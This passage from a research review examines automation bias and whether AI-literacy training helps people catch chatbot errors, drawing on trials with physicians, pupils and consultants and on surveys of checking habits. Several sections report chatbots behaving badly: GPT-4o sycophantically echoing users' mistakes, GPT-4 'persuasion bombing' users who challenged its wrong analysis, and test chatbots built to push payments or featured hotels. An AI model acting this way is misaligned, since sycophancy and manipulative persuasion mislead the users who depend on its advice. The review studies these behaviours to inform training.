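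Trained physicians scored 11.6 points lower with flawed advice than with error-free advice. Training protected them only to the extent that untrained physicians would have lost more. If untrained physicians had scored 80% with error-free advice and 60% with flawed advice, they would have lost 20 points, and the course would have prevented 8.4 points of that loss. If they had scored 70% and 58.4%, they would have lost the same 11.6 points as trained physicians. The course would then have made physicians better at diagnosis with ChatGPT's help, but no better at resisting its errors. Comparing the two groups' scores with error-free advice would also show whether training had made physicians reject good advice.

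Such a trial would have to be much larger. If scores varied as much as they did in Lahore, a study with 22 physicians in each of the four groups would have a good chance of detecting the protection only if it was at least 11 or 12 points. If training cut the loss by a third, from 21 points to 14, detecting the effect would take about 240 physicians. A cut of that size would match the reduction in commission errors among Skitka's student crews. A hospital that planned to train everyone could still run the comparison by randomly choosing who took the course first and testing both groups before the rest took it.

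The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better alone. The team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included such a group, and all 58 physicians in that trial had also received AI training. Those who could use a chatbot scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. If the two trials were comparable, even a chatbot with errors in half its recommendations would have raised physicians' average score, but the trials had different physicians and may have used different cases.

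The earlier trial's abstract concludes that the result underscores "the critical need for AI education". But the trial included only trained physicians. It supports giving them a chatbot, but doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have gained just as much from one.

### Automation bias or wrong information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the explanation for the 2025 result. They argue that it looks more like the known effect of wrong information on reasoning than like automation bias.

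Errors after bad AI advice reflect automation bias if the physicians stopped examining the evidence for themselves once they had read the advice. But a physician can also study a case carefully and be misled, as when a referral letter names the wrong disease. A drop in scores fits either explanation. To establish automation bias, researchers would have to show that physicians searched less because they had the AI's answer, or that the same errors did less harm when they came from a colleague.

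Research on diagnosis makes the objection plausible. *Effects of interacting with a large language model* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2024) summarises decades of findings that doctors form their first hypotheses within minutes and hardly ever add others later. They also tend to choose tests that would confirm their first idea and to interpret new findings in its favour. An early wrong suggestion could do damage in this way whether it came from a chatbot or a consultant.

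The best remedy depends on which side of this dispute is right. If physicians accept advice without looking at the evidence, reminding them to check and letting them see the aid fail might help. But if the aid's wrong diagnosis has already shaped how a physician reads the case notes, a reminder to reread them may do little. In that case, it would make more sense to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice, or to mark the recommendations that are likely to be wrong.

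There is some evidence that clinicians defer more to an AI when they see its suggestion before forming their own judgment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports this effect, which was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. However, people who answer first can still give up a correct answer, as the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed.

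In a follow-up trial, the Lahore team tested the other approach, marking doubtful recommendations (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families.

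Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the course had left room for improvement. The result doesn't settle the dispute over automation bias, because a red light could prompt a trusting physician to check the advice and could also make a physician who had already absorbed the advice reconsider.

The signals may work less well on a chatbot's natural errors. The researchers deliberately inserted the errors in this trial, so three other models were likely to disagree with them. Models trained on similar text may naturally make the same mistake, and the light would then be green. The physicians may also have followed the light instead of examining the case. Because they saw both signals together, the trial can't separate the effect of the case-by-case light from that of the general accuracy figure.

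### Comparisons of trained and untrained clinicians

Kämmer and colleagues did assign training at random in their experiment. In it, 158 fourth-year medical students at the Charité in Berlin diagnosed two emergency cases with help from either ChatGPT or a recently qualified doctor. Half the students in each condition first read a page that described three causes of diagnostic error (limited knowledge, overconfidence and settling on a diagnosis too early) and suggested questions to ask ChatGPT or the doctor.

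This design has four groups, but they are not the groups needed to isolate the effect of the Lahore course. The training was meant to make students consider more diagnoses, not check the assistant's claims. Everyone in the ChatGPT condition, trained or not, learned that ChatGPT can invent things. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so students had a chance to resist bad advice only if their assistant happened to give some. The experiment did log every click and chat message, a record of how students searched that would also help test the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

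A comparison of working nurses gives only weak evidence that training helps. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian centre. Those trained in AI governance were more likely to use a warning system as the procedures required. The association weakened when the researchers adjusted for nurses' knowledge of AI law. This adjustment could hide a real benefit, because training may work by increasing that knowledge. But the association was also not statistically significant after the researchers weighted the data. The study did not assign training at random, and following the procedure correctly does not ensure that a nurse will catch a false alarm.

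Other studies measure performance after training but have no untrained group for comparison. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* found that general practitioners and internists scored higher with AI after a course than before it, but the improvement may have come from practice rather than the course.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did. So the students could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. A hospital would therefore learn little about whether its trainees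 had caught the AI's errors by asking how much it had influenced them.

Clinical experience may protect doctors more than a short course does, but it also has limits. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

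| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Clinicians in some other experiments resisted wrong advice better. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that incorrect AI advice misled laypeople but not primary care providers who were diagnosing skin disease. The providers performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation.

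By contrast, in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they rated them less trustworthy on average than the correct ones. The article contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which dermatologists relied on AI very little and followed its correct advice more than its incorrect advice. These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but one possible reason is that specialists judging images in their own field have a better initial answer to compare with the AI's.

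### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

Physicians normally find out what happens to at least some of their patients, and this might teach them when an AI is wrong, as seeing the aid fail taught the Berlin students. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), with two experiments on a total of 223 people who said they were practising doctors.

Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

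| | Experiment 1: drug worked equally well for all | Experiment 2: drug did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and afterwards rated it as more effective for those patients. In the second experiment, they also judged that a useless drug had a substantial effect.

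The doctors' own treatment decisions made the AI's mistake harder to detect. In the first experiment, the average doctor saw about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the others, but only because the doctors had treated more of the first group. A doctor who kept a rough count of recoveries would have thought the AI was right. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare recovery rates among treated patients with each label. To see how much the drug helped the "highly sensitive" patients, a doctor also needed to know how they fared without it, and the average doctor had left only about three of them untreated.

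In the second experiment, doctors had better evidence that the drug was useless. They left about 25 patients untreated on average, and about 18 of these recovered anyway. The doctors' ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Some doctors may have been judging how often treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered untreated.

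The Berlin students had much clearer feedback, because the warning light showed them whether each repair had worked. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, participants could not tell from any single recovery that a label was wrong. Many medical errors are similarly hard to detect, because patients can recover despite the wrong treatment or deteriorate despite the right one.

The doctors had also received no training or warning about the AI's errors. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system may be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and nothing else is known about the patient. Two of their earlier experiments found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, who were not told that the labels came from an AI. Like the objection to the Lahore trial, this suggests that people may be responding to an authoritative label and not specifically to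 a machine. Trust in the AI didn't explain the doctors' behaviour in the first experiment, where those who rated it as more reliable were not detectably more influenced by its labels.

Clinicians in Kenya did learn from feedback on their own mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied an assistant called AI Consult, which rated clinicians' work red, yellow or green during real visits. Over time, clinicians who received the alerts made fewer of the common mistakes that trigger a red rating, even before the assistant responded. Error rates were substantially higher in visits that ended on red than in those that ended on yellow or green, so the ratings were informative. This kind of learning can improve care without making clinicians better at recognising a mistaken alert, for which they would also need to be told when AI Consult had been wrong.

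## Short courses for students and consultants

Every physician in the Lahore trial had taken a 20-hour course, so the trial could not show what the course had changed. Other researchers have compared people who took a course lasting between four minutes and two hours with people who did not. Most of these courses combined facts about how AI works and fails with advice on writing prompts, and a few also had people practise judging answers.

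### A workshop and a test with faulty prompts

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of behaviour. It tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop first covered how a chatbot generates text, why its answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why fluent wording is no reason to accept them. The pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers, then split into small groups, each with a goal and a first attempt at a prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it and judged the result against the goal. If the answer fell short, they rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation. The exercises covered different subjects from the later test.

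Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 from classes that had not had the workshop each worked through six science problems in 90 minutes with the help of a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The problems were on paper, so pupils could not paste the full text into the chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers did not tell the pupils.

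If a pupil has to explain why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, entering only "Why is metal cold?" into a chatbot will probably produce a general answer that doesn't address the question. After reading the chatbot's answer, pupils rated whether it was correct, asked follow-up questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
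|---|---|---|
| Inadequate prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Adequate prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an inadequate prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Chance could easily explain the difference for adequate prompts, but it is unlikely to explain the other three. The largest difference is in follow-up questions, but that row covers only pupils who had accepted an inadequate prompt, and the workshop may have changed which pupils those were. Combining that row with the first avoids this problem. Workshop pupils accepted an inadequate prompt and then asked nothing further about 21% of the time, compared with about 48% for the others.

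Workshop pupils were also better at judging the chatbot's answers. Pupils in both groups were more likely to call an answer correct if it came from an adequate prompt, but the difference was larger among workshop pupils. This measure of accuracy is indirect because the researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, and so could not mark the answers each pupil saw. They relied on a separate check that adequate prompts generally produced good answers and inadequate ones poor answers.

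The workshop may not explain all of these differences. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, and they had no measure of the pupils' earlier ability in science. Their analysis accounts for each pupil answering several problems, but not for classmates sharing a teacher. Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test. If they were the less motivated ones, the workshop group would look better than it should, unless the other classes were missing similar pupils that day. The work was also ungraded, and a test after two days can't show whether the new habits last.

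The test also did not cover full verification, because Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded checking against outside sources from both the workshop and the test. Rejecting an inadequate prompt is closer to checking one's own question than to checking an answer, and asking a follow-up question still relies on the same chatbot.

### Better judgement or more caution

Workshop pupils accepted fewer prompts, both adequate and inadequate, than the other pupils, so they may simply have become warier. The gap between their acceptance rates for adequate and inadequate prompts was 23 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the other pupils. This suggests better judgement, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than one time in five. The workshop group also scored higher on a standard measure of how well people tell good items from bad ones, but that difference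 could also be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the workshop made unnecessary caution less harmful. Pupils without the workshop scored 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced an adequate prompt with their own than when they accepted one, while workshop pupils scored 1.6 points higher. A pupil who can write a good prompt loses little by rejecting another good one. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on their doubts more than it helped them notice problems.

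Reading a short text, without any practice, seems to have made pupils warier of ChatGPT's answers but no better at judging them. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their final school year to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Pupils spent about four minutes on the longer text. Both groups then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong.

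| | Brief introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |

The seven-point drop in wrong solutions accepted could easily be chance. The drop of nearly 18 points in right solutions accepted is less likely to be chance, although the study was small. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 25 points to 14.5, so the pupils who read the longer text were, if anything, worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

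Rejecting a wrong solution didn't often lead pupils to the right one, either. Across both groups, pupils rejected 69 wrong solutions and then chose the correct answer only 22 times, or 32%. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Puppart and Aru had picked wrong solutions that looked trustworthy at first, so finding the flaw meant working through the mathematics, which a text about how chatbots fail does not make easier.

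More specific facts may be more useful than a general account of hallucination because they can give people a reason to doubt some outputs more than others. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data.

### Feeling informed

The French workshop barely changed pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI, so a school that evaluated it by survey could have concluded that it had achieved almost nothing. One reason may be that nobody had formally validated the questionnaire for this age group. Pupils completed it before the test, answering questions such as whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, along with another questionnaire about how they monitor their own thinking. Neither score was related to their final marks (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04), and neither robustly predicted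 which prompts they accepted, how they judged answers or whether they asked follow-up questions.

In Estonia, a survey alone would have misled in the opposite direction, by overstating the benefit of the training. Pupils who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they did not rely on it any more appropriately. The text also covered ChatGPT's limitations, but pupils did not feel detectably better informed about those.

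A larger experiment found gains in both self-rated knowledge and behaviour, but no link between the two. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose whichever of two responses earns the higher reward. After each choice, the game explains a concept such as hallucination. Some examples deal with stereotypes, emotional appeals and manipulation.

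The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and gave priority to "featured" ones.

People who had played the game rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. Their odds of being persuaded were also 42% lower. If half of the video group had paid or booked as the chatbot prompted them to, about 37% of the game group would have done so. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero.

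But people with higher literacy scores were no harder to persuade, and the rise in those scores explained essentially none of the fall in persuasion. Trust in AI doesn't explain the fall either, because trust dropped by similar amounts in both groups. The examples of manipulation may have made players more wary, but the experiment did not test them separately from the rest of the game.

People can also be persuaded by a chatbot without over-relying on it, since giving to a charity is not an error and a featured hotel may be a good choice. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have made participants more resistant to honest persuasion as well as manipulation. Participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts. The experiment did not measure whether they tried to verify anything the chatbot told them.

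For an engineering course at Boston University, the only evidence about checking is students' self-reports. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes nine demonstrations of 10 to 15 minutes each. In one, the instructor gave a chatbot problems from the course and evaluated its answers. Of 60 students who had attended at least one demonstration, 25 said the series had changed how they used AI at least somewhat, and 21 said it had not changed it at all.

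Across all sections, with and without demonstrations, the share of students who said they re-solved problems to check the AI rose from 25% to 30% over the semester. The share who described only minimal or conditional checking rose from 5% to 12%. Geng and colleagues make no causal claim because students chose their own sections and one instructor gave all the demonstrations.

### Courses in prompting

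Prompting techniques are meant to improve a chatbot's answers, which would leave users with fewer errors to catch. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether these techniques reduce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong.

Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items in imagined survival scenarios, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final ranking. They completed two scenarios before the training and two after. Everyone watched a video that introduced sycophancy. A control group of 28 then learned five general rules for clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy, along with five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

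GPT-4o tended to repeat users' mistakes in its advice. A typical first ranking included about two items that were not among the experts' choices. The more of these wrong items a user had listed, the more wrong items GPT-4o recommended. Users also did worse in the end when the advice repeated a larger share of their own errors.

The special training reduced the odds that GPT-4o would repeat a user's wrong item in the same position by about three quarters relative to the control group. But it did not detectably change how many of the user's wrong items reappeared somewhere in the advice, or how accurate the final rankings were. Koyuturk and colleagues call the reduced copying an improvement in the advice, but their reported analyses do not show that the advice came closer to the experts' rankings. On a related measure, GPT-4o had agreed unusually closely with the specially trained group before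 the training, so part of the reduction may be a return to normal.

Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat items simply because they are prominent in the conversation. If so, asking the model for criticism will not remove the problem once a user has typed in a faulty ranking. It might be safer for users to ask for the model's ranking before entering their own, then compare the two.

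An older experiment raised the possibility that training can make people worse at catching errors. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a 2023 study of 758 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employees. About half had to decide which of a fictitious clothing company's three brands its chief executive should invest in. A spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong if a consultant simply gave it the materials and instructions.

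| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 clearly made consultants less accurate. Training may have made them worse still, but this is less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two GPT-4 groups about one time in eleven. It is very unlikely that the training improved accuracy by a worthwhile amount. Trained consultants also finished sooner than those who had GPT-4 without training, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

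Graders who did not know the correct brand gave higher coherence scores to the arguments of consultants with GPT-4, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager reading one of those wrong recommendations would therefore have been less likely to spot the mistake from the quality of the argument.

The article calls the training a "prompt engineering overview", but it also covered GPT-4's weaknesses, according to BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023). Consultants assigned to the brand problem learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for such work, saw an example of its reasoning failing, and were cautioned against relying on it heavily. They then practised with GPT-4 on a similar case that they had just solved unaided. The course took about half an hour.

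Many of these consultants accepted a wrong answer minutes after being warned about this kind of task. Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made them overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Overconfidence would fit their shorter working time, but the experiment did not test for it. The consultants may also have learned the wrong lesson from the practice case. Candelon and colleagues do not mention any feedback on whether GPT-4 had solved it correctly. The Berlin operators, by contrast, discovered during their own work that their aid had failed.

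On a separate set of creative tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who received training produced slightly better work than those who had only GPT-4. Perhaps the course led people to make fuller use of GPT-4, which helped when its output was good and hurt when it was misleading. Newer models may well solve the brand case, but similar training could still hurt on any task they get wrong.

### Asking the chatbot again

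Some of the consultants did question GPT-4's answers. An MIT Sloan article describes a follow-up study of 4,339 logged prompts from 72 BCG employees working on the brand problem. Many of them asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that when users challenged an analysis, GPT-4 produced more arguments for it, appealing to credibility, logic and emotion, instead of reconsidering it. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Stackpole puts the number of consultants at 244, which matches the total who had GPT-4 for this problem, so the 72 may be the ones who challenged its answers.

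This complicates the French workshop's most striking result, the rise in follow-up questions. Those questions were useful in the test because the usual problem was missing information, which pupils could supply. Among workshop pupils who had accepted inadequate prompts, those who asked more follow-up questions scored about five points higher out of 20 on their final answers, although they may have been more capable to begin with. In the consultants' task, however, GPT-4 already had the materials but reached the wrong conclusion, so asking it to justify that conclusion mostly produced a better defence of it. Consultants had to go back to the interviews to find the mistake.

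A course that teaches people to "question the AI" also needs to teach them where to look for answers. If the chatbot has misunderstood the task, the user can explain it again. But if the user doubts a fact or a conclusion, another reply from the same chatbot is weak evidence.

### Which lessons changed which behaviour

| Course | Content | Practice in judging answers | Main change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
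| French workshop | Facts and prompting | Repeated, against a stated goal | Fewer inadequate prompts accepted; more follow-up questions |
| Estonian text | Facts and prompting | None | Fewer right solutions accepted |
| Sycophancy training | Facts and prompting | None | Prompts that led to less direct copying of mistakes |
| LLMimic | Facts, including about manipulation | Choosing outputs in the role of the AI | Less persuasion, whether honest or not |
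| Consultants' training | Facts and prompting | One case | Faster work; possibly more errors |

The table can't establish that practice works and facts do not, because the courses also differed in length and content. The French workshop had the most practice and the most encouraging results. In the test, its pupils compared a prompt and its answer with a goal and then revised, which was roughly what they had rehearsed. But the workshop was also by far the longest course, and it taught facts and prompting too. The consultants had some practice and apparently gained nothing from it on the misleading case, but it lasted only part of half an hour, and the course presented it as a chance to try out techniques for using GPT-4.

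The tests also required different skills. Noticing that a prompt leaves out half the question is easier than finding a flaw in a plausible solution to a maths puzzle. The Estonian pupils might have done well on the French test, and the French pupils badly on the Estonian one. The French results show that a habit can carry over from one school subject to another after two days, but not that it carries over from spotting incomplete questions to spotting confident, well-argued mistakes.

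To find out which content matters, researchers could teach everyone the same facts, then randomly assign people to spend equal time on either prompting techniques or judging answers, with feedback on the ones they misjudged. The test would have to give participants access to an independent source so researchers could record who opened it.

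## Surveys of checking compared with usage records

Most evidence about whether people check chatbot answers at home and at work comes from surveys. Experimenters can plant errors in a chatbot's answers and watch what people do with them, but nobody does this outside experiments.

In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, part of a US non-profit that makes public-service advertisements, surveyed 1,503 US adults. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. According to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% thought it never does. Users and non-users were about equally likely to expect mistakes.

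The figures on checking come from a smaller group, the people who answered an open-ended question about whether they check AI results and, if so, why and how. The researchers received 951 answers, almost exactly the number of people in the sample who said they used generative AI, and discarded 61 as irrelevant. Of the other 890 people, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes, while 216 (24%) said they rarely or never do. Only 117 (13%) said they always check, but another 250 (28%) said only that they check, so some of them may always check too.

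Far fewer people, 226 (25%), said they compared AI output with another source, which could expose a false answer. They usually used a search engine or a website, and occasionally asked a second chatbot or an expert. Others looked for irrelevant passages, bad grammar or the wrong tone, which would not reveal a fluent factual mistake. The 25% is probably an underestimate, because many people who use a search engine may have answered "yes" without explaining how they check. Still, the survey does not show that all 75% verify AI output.

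The same survey tested the wording of warnings. People read sample texts and highlighted the words they found helpful and, separately, the words they disliked. In one short notice, "Verify the results" received about four favourable marks for each unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes" received 1.5. ChatGPT's disclaimer contains both kinds of sentence. In longer explanations, people liked reading that AI is constantly improving and particularly disliked reading that it gives inconsistent answers.

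The researchers recommend telling users about improvements, but this could give them a reason to check less. A popular notice may also be ineffective, since the earlier experiments on warnings found that people can be sceptical about AI in general without doubting the text in front of them. Some respondents asked for more practical information, such as how to check quickly, how often AI is wrong and which kinds of answer are more reliable. In the opening section's inequality, the first would lower c and the other two would improve the estimate of p.

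### How the question changes the figure

Two smaller surveys defined checking differently. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, recruited through social media and university and professional networks. Nearly all were under 35, and most used AI every day. The researchers counted people as verifying if they named an outside source they used to check AI output, such as Google or Wikipedia, and as not verifying if they chose only the option that they found AI's answers satisfactory.

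For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) questioned 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. They distinguished people who always verify from those who verify selectively or never.

| Sample | Who counts as checking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 890 people | People who said they always check | 13% |
| United States, 890 people | People who check at least sometimes | 75% |
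| Germany, Switzerland and elsewhere, 187 people | People who always verify | 38% |
| Germany, Switzerland and elsewhere, 187 people | People who verify always or selectively | 89% |
| Kenya and Nigeria, 411 people | People who named any outside source | 84.6% |

The highest figures come from surveys that define verifying most loosely. The measure used in Kenya and Nigeria set no minimum frequency, so someone who had looked up one answer in a year could count as verifying.

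In the German and Swiss answers, 51% of users said they check AI output selectively and 11% said they never check it. These answers could support opposite headlines, either that 89% of users verify AI output or that 62% rely on at least some output they haven't verified. Both are true, because people who check selectively count toward both figures.

This may explain some apparent contradictions between surveys. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. If that figure includes people who only sometimes skip the check, it is close to the 62%, even though it sounds like the reverse of the American result.

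They also cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI content. They recruited their own participants through a university, LinkedIn and email, and these people may have been more careful than most users. The questionnaire showed participants an example of a hallucination, which made some of them warier before they had finished answering.

Commercial surveys define checking in still other ways, and the companies behind them have an interest in the result. Resume Now, which sells a résumé builder, surveyed over 1,000 employed Americans for a report on what it calls the "AI oversight gap". Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports that 35% rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Resume Now grouped people who check occasionally with those who rarely do, whereas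 Google's survey counted people who check "sometimes" as checkers. "Reviewing" could also mean only rereading.

The meaning of the 35% also depends on whether it is a share of all workers or only of those who use AI. In the Resume Now survey, 52% of workers said AI plays some role at work, so 35% of all workers would be about two thirds of AI users, rather than about one third.

Omni Calculator surveyed more than 400 engineers and engineering students. Nearly nine in ten said they verify AI output before relying on it, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026). Engineers may well be unusually careful, but Omni Calculator runs a website of online calculators, so it also benefits if people don't trust AI with arithmetic.

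In CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI*, an even higher share of workers, 97%, said they begin a work decision with their own judgement or that of colleagues or managers. This doesn't show whether they check an AI's answer once they have one.

Cawley's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (2026), an October 2026 article on the website TechRadar, is at the other extreme, with a headline claiming that "barely any workers" verify information from AI. Google's survey lends some support to that claim if only the 13% who said "always" count as verifying, but contradicts it if people who check sometimes also count.

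### What conversation logs record

Usage records avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* analyses how people behaved in 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. In 1,209 of these, Claude produced an "artifact", a finished item such as a document or a working app.

People making artifacts gave Claude more direction than people in other conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. With this many conversations, chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest gap.

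Anthropic finds the drop noteworthy because Claude struggles most with complex tasks. But the kind of task could explain the drop. Someone designing a party invitation has few facts to check, and someone building an app can test it by using it, which is often a better check than asking Claude about it. The size of the 3.7-point drop is also hard to judge without knowing how often people normally check facts. It would be large if they did so in a tenth of conversations and modest if they did so in half.

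A more serious limitation is that the conversation log contains only what people type to the chatbot. In Kenya and Nigeria, 64.5% of respondents said they used Google to check AI output. If they do this in another browser tab, the log won't record it, just as it won't record a call to a colleague or a look at the original contract.

People can also look more careful in a log than they are. Someone who asks "Are you sure about that date?" may seem to be checking a fact, but the only new evidence they get is another answer from the same chatbot. The share of conversations with visible fact-checking could therefore be higher or lower than the share in which people verified something.

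Logs of clicks on sources have similar gaps. They miss people who ignore the links and do their own search, and they include people who click out of curiosity. The Theta experiment, in which most people never opened a source, avoided the first problem by ruling out web searches. But its participants had little to lose from a mistake, and they may check more when an answer matters to them.

### Counting people and counting answers

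Even complete logs would give a lower figure than most surveys, because surveys count people and logs count conversations or answers. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot ten questions a week and, as in Google's survey, 13 always check the answers and another 62 check at least sometimes. If those 62 check one answer in ten, the group checks 192 of its 1,000 answers. Even if everyone described their habits accurately, a survey would show that 75% of people check, while a log would show that they checked 19% of answers.

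Logs also give more weight to heavy users. If the 13 people who check everything have time for only half as many questions, the share of answers checked falls to 14%, while the survey figure stays the same.

A low rate of checking in usage logs does not by itself show that people misreport how often they check, though the surveys contain some signs that they do.

### Why people may overstate their checking

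Employers and teachers tell people to check AI output, and chatbots display notices with the same advice, so admitting to not checking can feel like admitting to carelessness. One worker in Google's survey wrote that company policy required checking every response, but described using another tool to check only those that "seem suspect". Another respondent wrote "I always check if I'm not sure". Some people who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify also admitted to relying on AI summaries without checking them. These people seem to use "always" to mean whenever they think checking is necessary.

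Some people still admit to not checking, even though it may make them look bad. Nearly a quarter of the Americans said they rarely or never check, and one gave "laziness" as the reason. This is easier to admit on an anonymous online form than in a conversation with a manager.

Memory may also inflate the figures. People probably remember a check that uncovered an invented reference better than the many answers they used without checking. When people in Google's survey explained why they check, several mentioned mistakes they had caught. None of these surveys tested whether such memories lead people to overestimate how often they check, but the pilots who remembered signs of a nonexistent fire show that people can sincerely recall evidence they never saw.

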